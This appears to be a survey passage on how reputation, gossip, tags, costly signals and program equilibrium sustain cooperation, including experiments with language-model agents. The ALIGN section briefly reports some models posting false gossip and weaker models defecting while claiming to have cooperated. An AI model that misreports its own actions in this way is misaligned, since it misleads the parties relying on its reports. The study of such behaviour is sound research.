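| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
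| Reputation with deeper history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Reputation helped a good deal in two of the games, a little in the public goods game and not at all in the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, the combined payoff depends only on whether the investor hands over the money, because sharing just divides it differently. The high score of 0.67 therefore means that investors trusted their partners about two thirds of the time, and it would be the same if no partner ever shared.

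### Why histories helped so little

Surprisingly, the models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history yet. This difference may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time, because all agents without a history are in their first round. The models punished defectors by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time.

The deeper history lowered the score in all four games, though only slightly in the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma. Showing fewer past rounds also tended to improve results in the prisoner's dilemma. In theory, the deeper history should have helped, because an agent needs it to judge whether a past defection was justified, as rules like Simple Standing require. Tewolde and colleagues rely on such a rule to prove that reputation can sustain cooperation.

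In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post about the benchmark, lead researcher Tewolde offers two possible explanations. The extra information may have been clutter, and the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting it. The agents' written reasoning fits both explanations. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation, far more often than under any other mechanism.

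The models may also have had more trouble valuing their own future record than reading a partner's history. In the stag hunt, average payoffs rose from 3.67 without a mechanism to 4.96 out of 5 with reputation, which was higher than with repetition, mediation or contracts, so the models could use a history to predict a partner's move. A partner's good record in that game is evidence that cooperating is safe and immediately profitable. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent can use the same record to find someone to exploit, and it has a reason not to only if it values its own future record.

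Reputation might do better in a population where users switch to more successful models. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated this switching, the scores for repetition, mediation and contracts all rose to 0.99 or higher. They could not run the simulation for reputation, because agents in that setting have no fixed opponents whose results can be compared. They also caution that the scores apply only to these implementations, and that presenting reputations differently could change the ranking.

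### Agents that write reputations and cut links

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that gives language-model agents some influence over whom they meet. After each encounter, an agent writes an opinion of its partner in ordinary language and adds a score from −1 to 1, updating its earlier opinion if the two have met before. It also writes down how it thinks others see it. Then it decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for future interactions.

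An agent that is pleased or annoyed with its partner can gossip to another agent of its choice. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, taking into account the speaker's reputation and how much earlier gossip it has found unreliable. It then updates its opinion of the agent in question and may drop that agent as a contact. It can't add an agent it has never met, even if the gossip is good. The language model makes all these decisions in response to prompts, without a fixed formula.

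Ren, Fu and colleagues tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, with five runs for each of three scenarios. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In another, residents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that would make their homes less comfortable. In the third, an agent promised an investor a share of the returns and could later break the promise. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are the cooperation rates over the last five rounds:

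| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reputations without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip without reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The full system also reached 0.95 in the prisoner's dilemma with two other models, Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reputations or gossip, agents using these models reached 0.10 and 0.25, respectively.

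### What gossip added

Gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents kept their own assessments of others' reputations. These differences are within the margins of error Ren, Fu and colleagues report, so gossip may have had no effect.

Gossip seems to have mattered more when agents kept no reputations. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was then 46% with gossip and 9% without it. Ren, Fu and colleagues write in their text that cooperation fell below 20% when they removed either the reputations or the whole system, but their table shows rates below 20% only when the whole system was removed. The 46% is uncertain, with a margin of 21 points, and the 26% in the investment scenario has a margin of 34.

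With only 20 agents, each could soon learn about many of the others directly. Gossip couldn't lead an agent to a new partner, because agents could link only with those they had met. In the energy scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so it contained few warnings. Gossip would probably help more in a large population, where agents mostly deal with strangers, but the experiment did not include one.

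### What choosing partners added

Cooperation collapsed among the agents that could form links but had no reputations or gossip. The experiment can't show how much of the 93% depended on partner choice, because no version combined reputations with randomly assigned partners.

Network diagrams from individual runs show agents with high reputations in dense clusters and agents with low reputations on the outside. This pattern suggests that agents sort by reputation, but Ren, Fu and colleagues did not compare the links with what chance would produce. Wang, Suri and Watts did make that comparison in their study.

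The agents' behaviour changed too much for sorting alone to explain the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described ten of the agents as altruistic and cooperative and the other ten as self-interested. Even if the altruists always cooperated, an overall cooperation rate of 93% means that the self-interested agents cooperated in at least 86% of their games. Without reputations or gossip, the altruists must have defected at least 82% of the time. These figures assume all agents played equally often. If isolated defectors played fewer games, the overall rate would have risen without any change in behaviour.

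The agents may have cooperated to keep their partners, or they may have been responding to the prompts. RepuNet regularly prompts each agent to describe its own standing, which could remind it to behave well even if no other agent ever acts on its reputation. Ren, Fu and colleagues did not test the system with only this step removed. They also did not test it without the altruists, whose early cooperation may have given the other agents a partner worth keeping.

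### Public gossip among self-interested agents

Reputation experiments with language-model agents began a little earlier. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game, with all agents in a population running on the same model. Each agent saw only what its partner had done in its latest round, what that partner's previous partner had done in its own, and so on.

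In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that the agents in that experiment got their information from a central source and that the game had a fixed end. If everyone knows which round is the last, defecting is best in that round. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then brings no later benefit, so defecting is best there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Cooperation in such a game may reflect a model's habits more than its response to incentives. Zhu and colleagues also object that RepuNet included altruists.

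In their own system, ALIGN, they tell every agent to care only about its own long-term payoff. In the main experiment, nine agents played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, alternating between donating and receiving. No two agents met twice, and each agent made four decisions as a donor over 36 rounds.

Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient then posted a message about it to everyone, choosing one of five tones: praise, neutral, mockery, complaint or criticism. The messages stayed in a public log, which future donors could read before deciding whether to help.

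### How patient agents must be

Suppose donors help everyone except agents with a report of defection against them. An agent that always helps pays c as a donor, gets b as a recipient in its next encounter, pays c again, and so on. With a discount factor of γ, helping is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses to help saves c, but once the report is public it gets no more help, so refusing is worth 0. Helping is at least as good if

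γ ≥ c/b

With b = 5 and c = 1, γ must be at least 0.2. The prompts set it to 0.99, so agents had a strong reason to cooperate if they expected others to follow this strategy. Universal defection is also stable. Cooperation also depends on honest reports, but in this model a recipient gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth.

The strategy that Zhu and colleagues use in their proof has the same weakness as image scoring. Donors who refuse to help a known defector damage their own records, so the threat to refuse is not credible. ALIGN agents could avoid this with a rule such as Simple Standing, because the log also contains earlier complaints about the agent they refused to help.

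### Results by model

Zhu and colleagues ran ALIGN on eight models, with five runs each. In the "endless" games below, the prompt told agents that play would continue indefinitely, but these games also stopped after a fixed number of rounds. The last column covers a prisoner's dilemma version in which both agents act at once and then gossip about each other. In that version, five agents played four games each.

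| Model | Donation game, endless, no gossip | Donation game, endless, gossip | Donation game, known end, gossip | Prisoner's dilemma, endless, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
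| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the other four as chat models. The reasoning models cooperated only when agents could gossip and the game had no known end, which are the conditions under which the theory allows cooperation. They also tended to cooperate more as the discount factor increased. This qualifies the common finding that better reasoning makes models less cooperative. Better reasoning makes them defect when defecting benefits them more, but it also helps them recognise when a reputation is valuable. In one example, the DeepSeek reasoning model weighed an immediate gain of 1 against a loss of 5 each time a future donor refused to help it.

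GPT-4o mini behaved differently. With gossip, it cooperated 96% of the time even when it knew when the game would end. In the prisoner's dilemma version, it cooperated 91% of the time without any gossip. RepuNet's agents ran on the same model, and half had prompts describing them as altruists, but without reputations or gossip they cooperated in only 9% of their games. The payoffs and prompts differed, and RepuNet's agents had more time to react to each other's defections. Results for one model in one setting therefore don't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

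The endless games depended on agents believing the prompt's claim that the game would not end. Nine agents can form only 36 pairs, so if no two agents may meet twice, the game must end after 36 rounds. An agent that noticed this would have had the same reason to defect as one that knew when the game would end. On a real network, agents would estimate for themselves how long their interactions will continue, and they might also know when their owner plans to shut them down.

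Besides providing gossip, the gossip versions told agents in the prompt that messages would remain visible to future agents, who might act on them. Some versions also explained how to find an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues report that this explanation helped some weaker models but was not the main reason for cooperation.

### Defectors and false gossip

To test how ALIGN handles exploitation, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as its record of defection grew. Since no two agents met twice, each donor must have learned about the defector from gossip. Agents can ostracize a defector in this way even when they cannot choose their partners.

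In a harder test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two colluders. Zhu and colleagues explain that capable agents compared the accusations with their own experience and with other messages. But if the usual matching rule applied, the colluders met only once, so they had little chance to praise each other. The test is therefore better evidence of resistance to false accusations than to false praise. False praise would be easier to produce on a network where one owner can run many agents.

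Ordinary agents also posted false messages without being told to. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when he had defected, and Qwen3 condemned a donor who had helped. In the prisoner's dilemma version, only about 40% of the messages about a defection had a negative tone. Cooperation could survive inaccurate gossip partly because most agents cooperated, which left few defections to report. A population with many defectors would need more accurate gossip to sustain cooperation.

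In another version, donors could also report on their own behaviour. Strong reasoning models mostly cooperated and reported honestly. Weaker models sometimes defected but claimed to have cooperated, which reduced their own long-run payoffs.

### Words compared with binary signals

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. When the agents had no shared understanding of what the digits meant, cooperation fell sharply. The Q-learners described earlier had the same difficulty with labels. The language-model agents' ability to read didn't help here because a bare digit has no meaning of its own.

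Telling the agents that 1 was positive and 0 negative solved part of the problem. Several models still cooperated less than they did with full messages, while others apparently cooperated about as much with only the digits. Zhu and colleagues argue that written gossip works better because agents also learn from it what behaviour the community expects. Models might also be less likely to ignore a written criticism than a 0 in a list. The digits replaced both the text and the five tones, so the test can't show which mattered.

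### Why ALIGN and CoopEval disagree

With ALIGN's gossip, cooperation in the donation game averaged 86% across the eight models, whereas CoopEval's reputation score was 0.32. Much of this gap comes from the choice of games. CoopEval's average includes the traveler's dilemma, where reputation achieved nothing, and ALIGN's agents did worse in the prisoner's dilemma than in the donation game. Comparing only the prisoner's dilemma results gives a smaller gap:

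| | ALIGN | CoopEval, reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Five agents running on the same model | A mix of six models |
| Benefit and cost | b = 5, c = 1 | b = 2, c = 1 |
| Future | Endless, with a discount factor of 0.99 | 80% chance of another round |
| Information | Written judgements by past partners | Moves from the last three rounds |
| Cooperation without reputation | 12% | 10% |
| Cooperation with reputation | 65% | 41% |

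The advantage of cooperating was much larger in ALIGN's version than in CoopEval's. In ALIGN, an agent that always cooperates with other cooperators earns a discounted total of 400, while one that defects once and is never helped again earns 5. The corresponding totals in CoopEval are 5 and 2, leaving out the constant. Cooperation is the better choice in both, but in CoopEval a modest doubt about whether others will reward it is enough to make defection better.

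The evidence on this explanation is mixed. ALIGN agents generally cooperated more when the discount factor was higher. In CoopEval, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% gave agents a stronger reason to cooperate, yet reputation tended to work less well. Neither experiment tested whether changing b and c would close the gap.

Mixing models in a population may also make cooperation harder. Agents running on the same model probably interpret a message or a refusal in similar ways, which gives them something close to a shared norm, while six different models may each interpret the same history differently. Tewolde and colleagues also suspect that a few uncooperative agents could spoil cooperation for everyone. ALIGN's agents coped with a single agent that always defected, but such an agent is easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues' main comparison did not mix models, so the effect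 of mixing is untested.

The form of the information could matter too. An ALIGN agent reads that a donor "undermines trust", while a CoopEval agent reads a list of moves and has to judge them itself. The test with digits shows that wording can make a difference, but neither experiment compared written judgements with a list of moves. A direct test would give ALIGN's gossip to CoopEval's mixed population and keep the payoffs and the chance of another round the same.

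Neither system lets an agent refuse a partner. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects to protect itself therefore damages its own record, and its next partner will probably defect too. Letting agents refuse suspected defectors could stop this chain. RepuNet's agents could drop such partners, but half of them had instructions to be altruistic in the prisoner's dilemma. None of these experiments gave partner choice to a population entirely of self-interested language-model agents, so it remains unclear whether such agents would use reputations to find partners to cooperate with or partners to exploit.

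## Labels and signals that announce cooperation

Reputation only works if somebody saw what an agent did earlier and passed it on. Without shared history or witnesses, two agents have to rely on what they can see when they meet, such as a name, a greeting or a badge. A tag is a visible label with no built-in link to behaviour. Cooperators that share a tag can help each other and refuse everyone else, but a defector gains even more by displaying it. A tag therefore stays useful only if defectors cannot copy it or cooperators can switch to a new one in time.

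### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, showed how a new signal could lift a population out of a bad outcome. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose everyone starts as a silent defector, which never helps and gives no signal. Then a few handshakers appear. They give a new signal that costs nothing, help anyone else who gives it and refuse everyone who doesn't. Later come mimics, which give the signal but never help. These are the payoffs to the agent named on the left:

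| | Meets silent defector | Meets handshaker | Meets mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handshaker | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Mimic | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Before any mimics appear, handshakers that make up a share y of the population earn 2y on average, and silent defectors earn 0. Handshakers do better however rare they are, because silent defectors can't exploit them. But they spread slowly at first because they seldom meet each other. Under the replicator dynamics, they take about 46 units of time to grow from 1% to 10% of the population, and another 5 to reach 50%.

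Once handshakers have taken over, everyone earns 2. If a mimic then appears, it gets help from every handshaker it meets. Because mimics also give the signal, handshakers can't use it to exclude them, and they fall behind mimics just as cooperators fall behind defectors under random matching. Mimics take over and payoffs return to 0. Robson concludes that signalling can produce the better outcome in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma only temporarily.

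*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes how the cycle can start again if signalling slightly reduces an agent's payoff. After the mimics have won, defectors that don't signal avoid this reduction and replace them, returning the population to its starting state. The reduction also means that handshakers need a minimum starting share to spread. If signalling reduces payoffs by 0.1, handshakers earn 2y − 0.1, where y is their share of the population, so they do better than silent defectors only when that share is above 5%.

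Handshakes are much more durable in a stag hunt. Suppose two stag hunters get 5 each, and an agent that hunts hare while its partner hunts stag gets 3. A mimic that signals and then hunts hare earns less than the agents it deceives earn with each other, so the signal only has to get enough agents to switch to stag together. Robson makes a similar argument for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents that retaliate can protect cooperation once a signal has started it.

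### Helping agents with a similar tag

A handshaker has both a signal and a rule for responding to it. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, tested whether cooperation could also form around labels that are initially assigned at random.

Each of their 100 agents has a tag t, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance T, which can't be negative. Agents meet at random and remember nothing. Agent A helps agent B if

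|t_A − t_B| ≤ T_A

An agent that helps loses 0.1 points, and the recipient gains 1. Each generation, every agent gets three chances to help a randomly chosen agent. It then compares its score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer leaves an offspring with the same tag and tolerance. One offspring in ten gets a new random tag, and one in ten gets a small random change in tolerance, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

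Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6% of encounters. In a typical run, tolerant agents did worse at first because they helped many agents that did not help them. By generation 70, the average tolerance had fallen from about 0.5 to 0.02, and agents helped in only 43% of encounters. But a few agents with low tolerance happened to have similar tags, so they helped each other and multiplied until 75% to 80% of the population belonged to one cluster.

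A cluster like this doesn't last. Its members gain little from low tolerance while nobody nearby exploits them, so their average tolerance drifts upwards, from 0.010 when a cluster forms to 0.027 when it ends. Eventually a mutant appears whose tag is close enough to receive their help but whose own tolerance is too low to return it. Its offspring share its tag and help each other, so they multiply and the old cluster dies out. Helping drops during the change and then recovers.

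The result depends on the settings. With only one or two chances to help per generation, agents helped in less than 5% of encounters. Riolo and colleagues explain that with more encounters, an agent has a better chance of meeting somebody that will help it, so agents with similar tags spread more easily. But when agents copied better performers with a probability that grew with the difference in scores, a single chance per generation was enough for 49%. The cost of helping mattered too:

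| Cost of helping (benefit 1) | Encounters in which agents helped |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.6% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% |
| 0.4 | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 24.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.2% |

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the cost is one third of the benefit, which is just before the decline starts.

### The missing option to refuse

The rule excludes mimics, agents that carry a group's tag without helping its members. An agent helps another whenever the difference between their tags is no greater than its tolerance. Tolerance can't fall below 0, so two agents with the same tag always help each other. Ten generations after a cluster has become dominant, 97% of its members have exactly the same tag, so an agent with that tag has to help nearly all of them even if its tolerance is zero.

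Critics reran the simulation but let tolerance fall just below zero, where an agent helped nobody. Helping fell to about 1.5% of encounters. Agents that shared a tag now faced an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with each other, and those that took help without giving it became more common.

The original modellers reproduced this collapse but attributed it partly to how often the changed model created defectors. This is plausible because when an agent's tolerance is close to zero, half of all changes in tolerance push it below zero, so about 5% of the agent's offspring help nobody. When the modellers made such mutations less common, or gave agents a separate trait that switched helping off, cooperation did emerge, though its extent depended on many settings. They accepted that defectors can invade any single tag group, but argued that overall cooperation depends on how quickly new cooperative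 groups replace the ones that defectors destroy.

Software agents can always refuse to help, whatever their tags, so the 73.6% figure doesn't show how well tags would work on an open network. The critics' 1.5% doesn't show this either, because it depends on one very high supply of defectors.

### Why new tags must appear quickly

Hales finds in *Change Your Tags Fast!* that tags must mutate faster than strategies, a requirement that appears to be general. *The Emergence of Symbiotic Groups Resulting From Skill-Differentiation and Tags* explains why. A cooperative group does well and grows until a defector arises inside it. The defector does better than the other members and multiplies, and the group then falls behind groups that still cooperate and dies. Cooperation survives in the population only if new groups form faster than defectors ruin old ones.

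Suppose a group has 50 members and one offspring in 1,000 turns into a defector. The first defector arrives after about 20 generations, or 1,000 births. If one offspring in 1,000 also gets a new tag, the group produces one founder of a new group in that time. A founder starts with nobody to cooperate with and will often fail. If only one in ten founders succeeds, the group needs at least ten to replace itself, so tags have to change at least ten times as often as strategies. This ratio doesn't depend on group size, because a larger group produces both founders and defectors proportionally faster.

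Mathematical analysis gives an exact condition for populations in which cooperators help only holders of their own tag. Let u be the rate of mutations that change just the strategy, and v the rate of mutations that change strategy and tag together. Over the long run, cooperators are more common than defectors if

b/c > 1 + 2u/v

With b = 3 and c = 1, v must be greater than u. An agent that turns into a defector and keeps its tag is surrounded by cooperators it can exploit, while one that also gets a new tag usually has none. If there are K tags and all mutations are equally likely, the condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1). Three tags are enough when b = 3, but at least twelve are needed when b = 1.2.

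Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) similarly find, in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, that cooperators benefit when agents have more signals to exchange before playing. The signals have no set meaning, and agents evolve different responses to them. One reason more signals help is that cooperators can more easily escape defectors that mimic them. If mimics have taken over one of two signals, a new cooperator that picks a signal at random has a 50% chance of finding the unused one. If they have taken over one of ten, its chance of finding an unused signal is 90%. A new defector that picks at random is also less likely to hit on the signal that cooperators currently use.

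Longer tags can work in the same way, and they change more often if each digit can mutate. At a mutation rate of 0.1% per digit, a 32-digit tag changes in about 3% of offspring. If tags change too fast, groups break up before their members can benefit from each other.

In all these models, defectors find the right tag by chance or inherit it, but a software agent could copy another agent's tag and display it in its next message. Adding more possible tags wouldn't slow this copying, and cooperators would have to replace their tag after almost every encounter with a stranger. They would also have to share the new tag with each other but not with defectors, which they can't do unless they already know whom to trust. A secret key shared by known partners could solve this problem within an existing group, but not between strangers.

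### Refusing suspicious partners

If defectors copy signals imperfectly, cooperators may still spot some of them and refuse to play. *Simulations of assortative matching* (Sobkowicz, 2004) added this option to signalling. Two agents play only if both agree, and an agent that stays single earns nothing. Defectors accept everybody, while cooperators refuse partners they take for defectors.

Cooperators can do better than defectors even if they sometimes fail to detect them. Suppose helping a partner lowers an agent's own payoff by c = 1 and raises the partner's by b = 3. Cooperators always recognise each other, and they spot a defector with probability d and refuse to help it. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns an average of 2x − (1 − x)(1 − d) per encounter and a defector earns 3x(1 − d). When nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators earn more than defectors if they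 spot more than a third of them. When only 10% cooperate, they have to spot more than five sixths.

In Sobkowicz's model, both disguise and detection cost something. Agent i identifies agent j correctly with probability

1 − r_i(1 − s_j)

where s is how openly an agent shows its type and r is the detecting agent's tendency to make errors. A perfectly disguised defector has s = 0, so a cooperator spots it with probability 1 − r. Reducing errors costs ρ(1/r − 1) per encounter. At ρ = 0.3, spotting half of the perfectly disguised defectors costs 0.3, and spotting 80% of them costs 1.2.

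The simulations had 1,000 agents whose strategy, openness and detection ability could all evolve. With ρ = 0.2, a fairly steady mixture of cooperators and defectors formed. With ρ = 0.3, cooperators dominated for long periods and sometimes made up almost the whole population. Detection was then wasted effort, and cooperators that put less effort into it did better. Only the best-disguised defectors survived. The cooperators fought off several invasions because enough of them could still recognise defectors. Around round 1,450, defectors invaded when few cooperators could recognise them, and they took over completely within 14 rounds.

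Once defectors had taken over, they stopped disguising themselves because there was nobody left to deceive. The occasional mutant cooperator still had no partners and soon disappeared, even though the lack of disguise should have made it easier for cooperators to return.

Cooperation removes the reason to keep checking for defectors, so the population becomes easiest to exploit when defectors are rarest. A long period of cooperation therefore doesn't show that agents can still protect themselves. An operator might counter this by subsidising detection or by sending in test defectors that cause occasional small losses to agents that have stopped checking. Sobkowicz's agents had no memory, but agents that recorded their own experiences would not have to detect the same defector twice.

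### Signals that only cooperators can afford

A costly signal keeps defectors out if cooperators gain by sending it and defectors don't. In a single donation game, a signal that reduces every sender's payoff by the same amount can't do this. When the benefit b is 3 and the cost c is 1, being accepted by a cooperator is worth 2 to another cooperator and 3 to a defector. Both therefore gain by sending a signal that reduces their payoff by less than 2, and only defectors gain if the reduction is between 2 and 3.

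Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated 1,800 agents that could each use any of 100 signals. Each signal had a fixed cost, drawn at random from 0 to 0.5, that was the same for all agents. Each agent also had a rule for whether to cooperate after seeing each signal. Agents met at random once per generation, and successful ones had more offspring.

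In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, some cooperation survived, but defection remained more common. Most often, one agent cooperated and the other defected. In a stag hunt, nearly all the agents ended up cooperating, as expected from the secret handshake.

Signals became common when the responses they drew raised their users' payoffs by more than the signals cost. That cost did not make the signals honest. *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation*, which presents an earlier version of the model, shows how cooperative responses arise. When few agents use a signal, a rule to cooperate with its users rarely applies and barely lowers its owner's payoff, so such rules can spread. The signal then becomes profitable and more agents adopt it, including defectors, until cooperating with its users is no longer profitable. In the 2026 simulations, cooperation was especially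 high when strategies changed infrequently and signals changed moderately often, which fits Hales's requirement. Cooperation also rose when agents played with neighbours on a grid, where local groups could keep a shared response to a signal for longer.

When partnerships last, a signal can have the same price for everyone and still keep defectors out, because acceptance is worth more to cooperators. Suppose partners stay together for five rounds on average but leave after a defection. A cooperator then earns 10 from a partnership, while a defector earns 3 and has to pay for the signal again to get another partner. Any price between 3 and 10 deters defectors and still leaves cooperators with a gain. At a price of 4, the cooperator is left with 6 and the defector with −1. The price still uses up 40% of what cooperation produces, and a hazing period has a similar drawback.

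An agent can signal that it is cooperative by helping, so that the effort of signalling also benefits the receiver. *Cooperating to show that you care* models a sender who can help a receiver, after which the receiver decides whether to trust the sender. When signalling is honest, senders help if they would repay trust and don't help if they would betray it. Signalling can be honest in this way if some senders have a stake in the receiver's success.

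Suppose helping takes 4.5 points from the sender and gives the receiver 6. If the receiver trusts the sender, betrayal gives the sender 5 and the receiver 0, while honoring the trust gives both 3. Without trust, both get 1. A sender with no stake in the receiver would betray it, so helping to win its trust would leave the sender with 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 it gets by doing nothing. A sender might instead value each point for the receiver at 0.7 of a point for itself, perhaps because their owners share profits. Helping then sets this sender back only 0.3, and it prefers honoring trust (worth 5.1 to it) to betrayal (worth 5). It therefore ends up with 4.8 if it helps, compared with 1.7 if it does nothing. The help is good evidence of a stake in this receiver, but not of how the sender would treat other agents.

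A signal can also separate cooperators from defectors if faking it reduces the sender's payoff more than giving it honestly does. In the single donation game, an honest sender must lose less than 2 and a faker more than 3, so a faker must lose more than 1.5 times as much. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* describes a theory that human emotions such as sympathy both motivate generosity and produce displays that are hard to fake. As the study's title indicates, small talk did not give defectors away. A language-model agent can write a warm greeting just as easily before a betrayal as before an honest exchange, so its words alone cannot separate the two types in this way.

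Sobkowicz gives a company's audited accounts as an example of a signal that is expensive to fake, since a dishonest company has to invent figures that will deceive an auditor instead of publishing its real ones. In his simulations, cooperators tended to dominate when disguise was expensive enough. An audit of a software agent would have to examine something that determines how the agent will act, such as readable source code, and confirm that the same code is running when the agent meets its partner.

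## Checking how a partner decides before playing

Software agents can be audited this way because the instructions that control a program are also a file that others can read. People and animals can't show how they will decide. If two agents exchange code before they play, each can check what the other will do, even if they have never met and nobody has kept a record of their past behavior. A defector then gains nothing by taking a new name, because its partners judge the code it is about to run.

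### Programs that cooperate only with copies

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) turned this idea into a game in which each owner submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's text as input and then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither owner could earn more by changing only their own program.

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two copies earn 2 each. If one owner submits a different program, the other owner's program defects and the first owner earns at most 0, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the programs play only once. A defector can copy a tag and still defect, but any program that copies this text exactly will cooperate with the original.

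This method can also enforce unfair deals. Tennenholtz proves that it can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others did their best to punish it. In the donation game, one program could cooperate every time while the other cooperates 60% of the time. The first would earn 0.8 and the second 2.4, and neither owner could gain by switching programs, because the other program would then always defect.

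For strangers, the bigger problem is that the programs' texts must match exactly. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that even an extra space would prevent a match. One owner might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Each program would cooperate with its own copy, but the two would defect against each other, and both owners would earn 0 instead of 2. If cooperative owners were evenly divided among ten wordings, each program would cooperate with only about a tenth of the others. Owners could agree on a text in advance, but strangers usually have no chance to do so.

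### Proving that the partner will cooperate

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues proposed a program that searches for a logical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The spacing and wording of the partner's code don't matter, because the proof is about behaviour. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the program never cooperates with a partner that defects, so nobody can exploit it.

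Two of these programs will also cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, applies when one can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof. Under the theorem, any such statement does have a proof. The statement "both programs cooperate" meets this condition, because if it has a proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate. The statement therefore has a proof, which both programs find, so they cooperate.

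Real programs can't search forever, but Oesterheld told Filan that, according to a later result by Critch, the argument still works if each program checks only proofs up to a certain length. The limits must be large enough, but they can differ between the two programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of these length-limited programs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

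A program that sounds more generous can do worse. Suppose it cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Löb's theorem then applies to the statement "both programs defect", so two copies defect against each other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) presents several such surprises and argues that even single games between programs that read each other remain poorly understood. An owner therefore shouldn't rely on intuition to predict how such a program will treat strangers.

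### Simulating the partner

An agent could also run its partner's program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at its partner. Otherwise, it simulates the partner's program playing against it and copies that program's choice.

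Suppose A and B both run this program with ε = 0.1. A draws the 90% option, so it simulates B. The simulated B also draws the 90% option and simulates A. This second A draws the 10% option and cooperates immediately. The simulated B copies that choice, and the real A copies the simulated B, so A cooperates. The chain can end only when a program draws the 10% option and cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice, so A cooperates however long the chain is. Each level has a 10% chance of being the last, so A's decision takes ten levels on average, counting A itself, and more than 50 only about once in 200 runs.

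Against a constant defector, the simulation returns defection, so the program defects 90% of the time and cooperates in the remaining 10%. The defector earns 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average, compared with the 2 it would earn by cooperating. A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower:

| ε | Average levels when two copies meet | Defector's payoff | Program's payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
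| 0.1 | 10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

A partner that switches from defection to cooperation loses c but raises its chance of receiving help by 1 − ε, so cooperation is its better choice if (1 − ε)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds for any ε below two thirds, so the owner can choose a small ε and the partner will still do better by cooperating.

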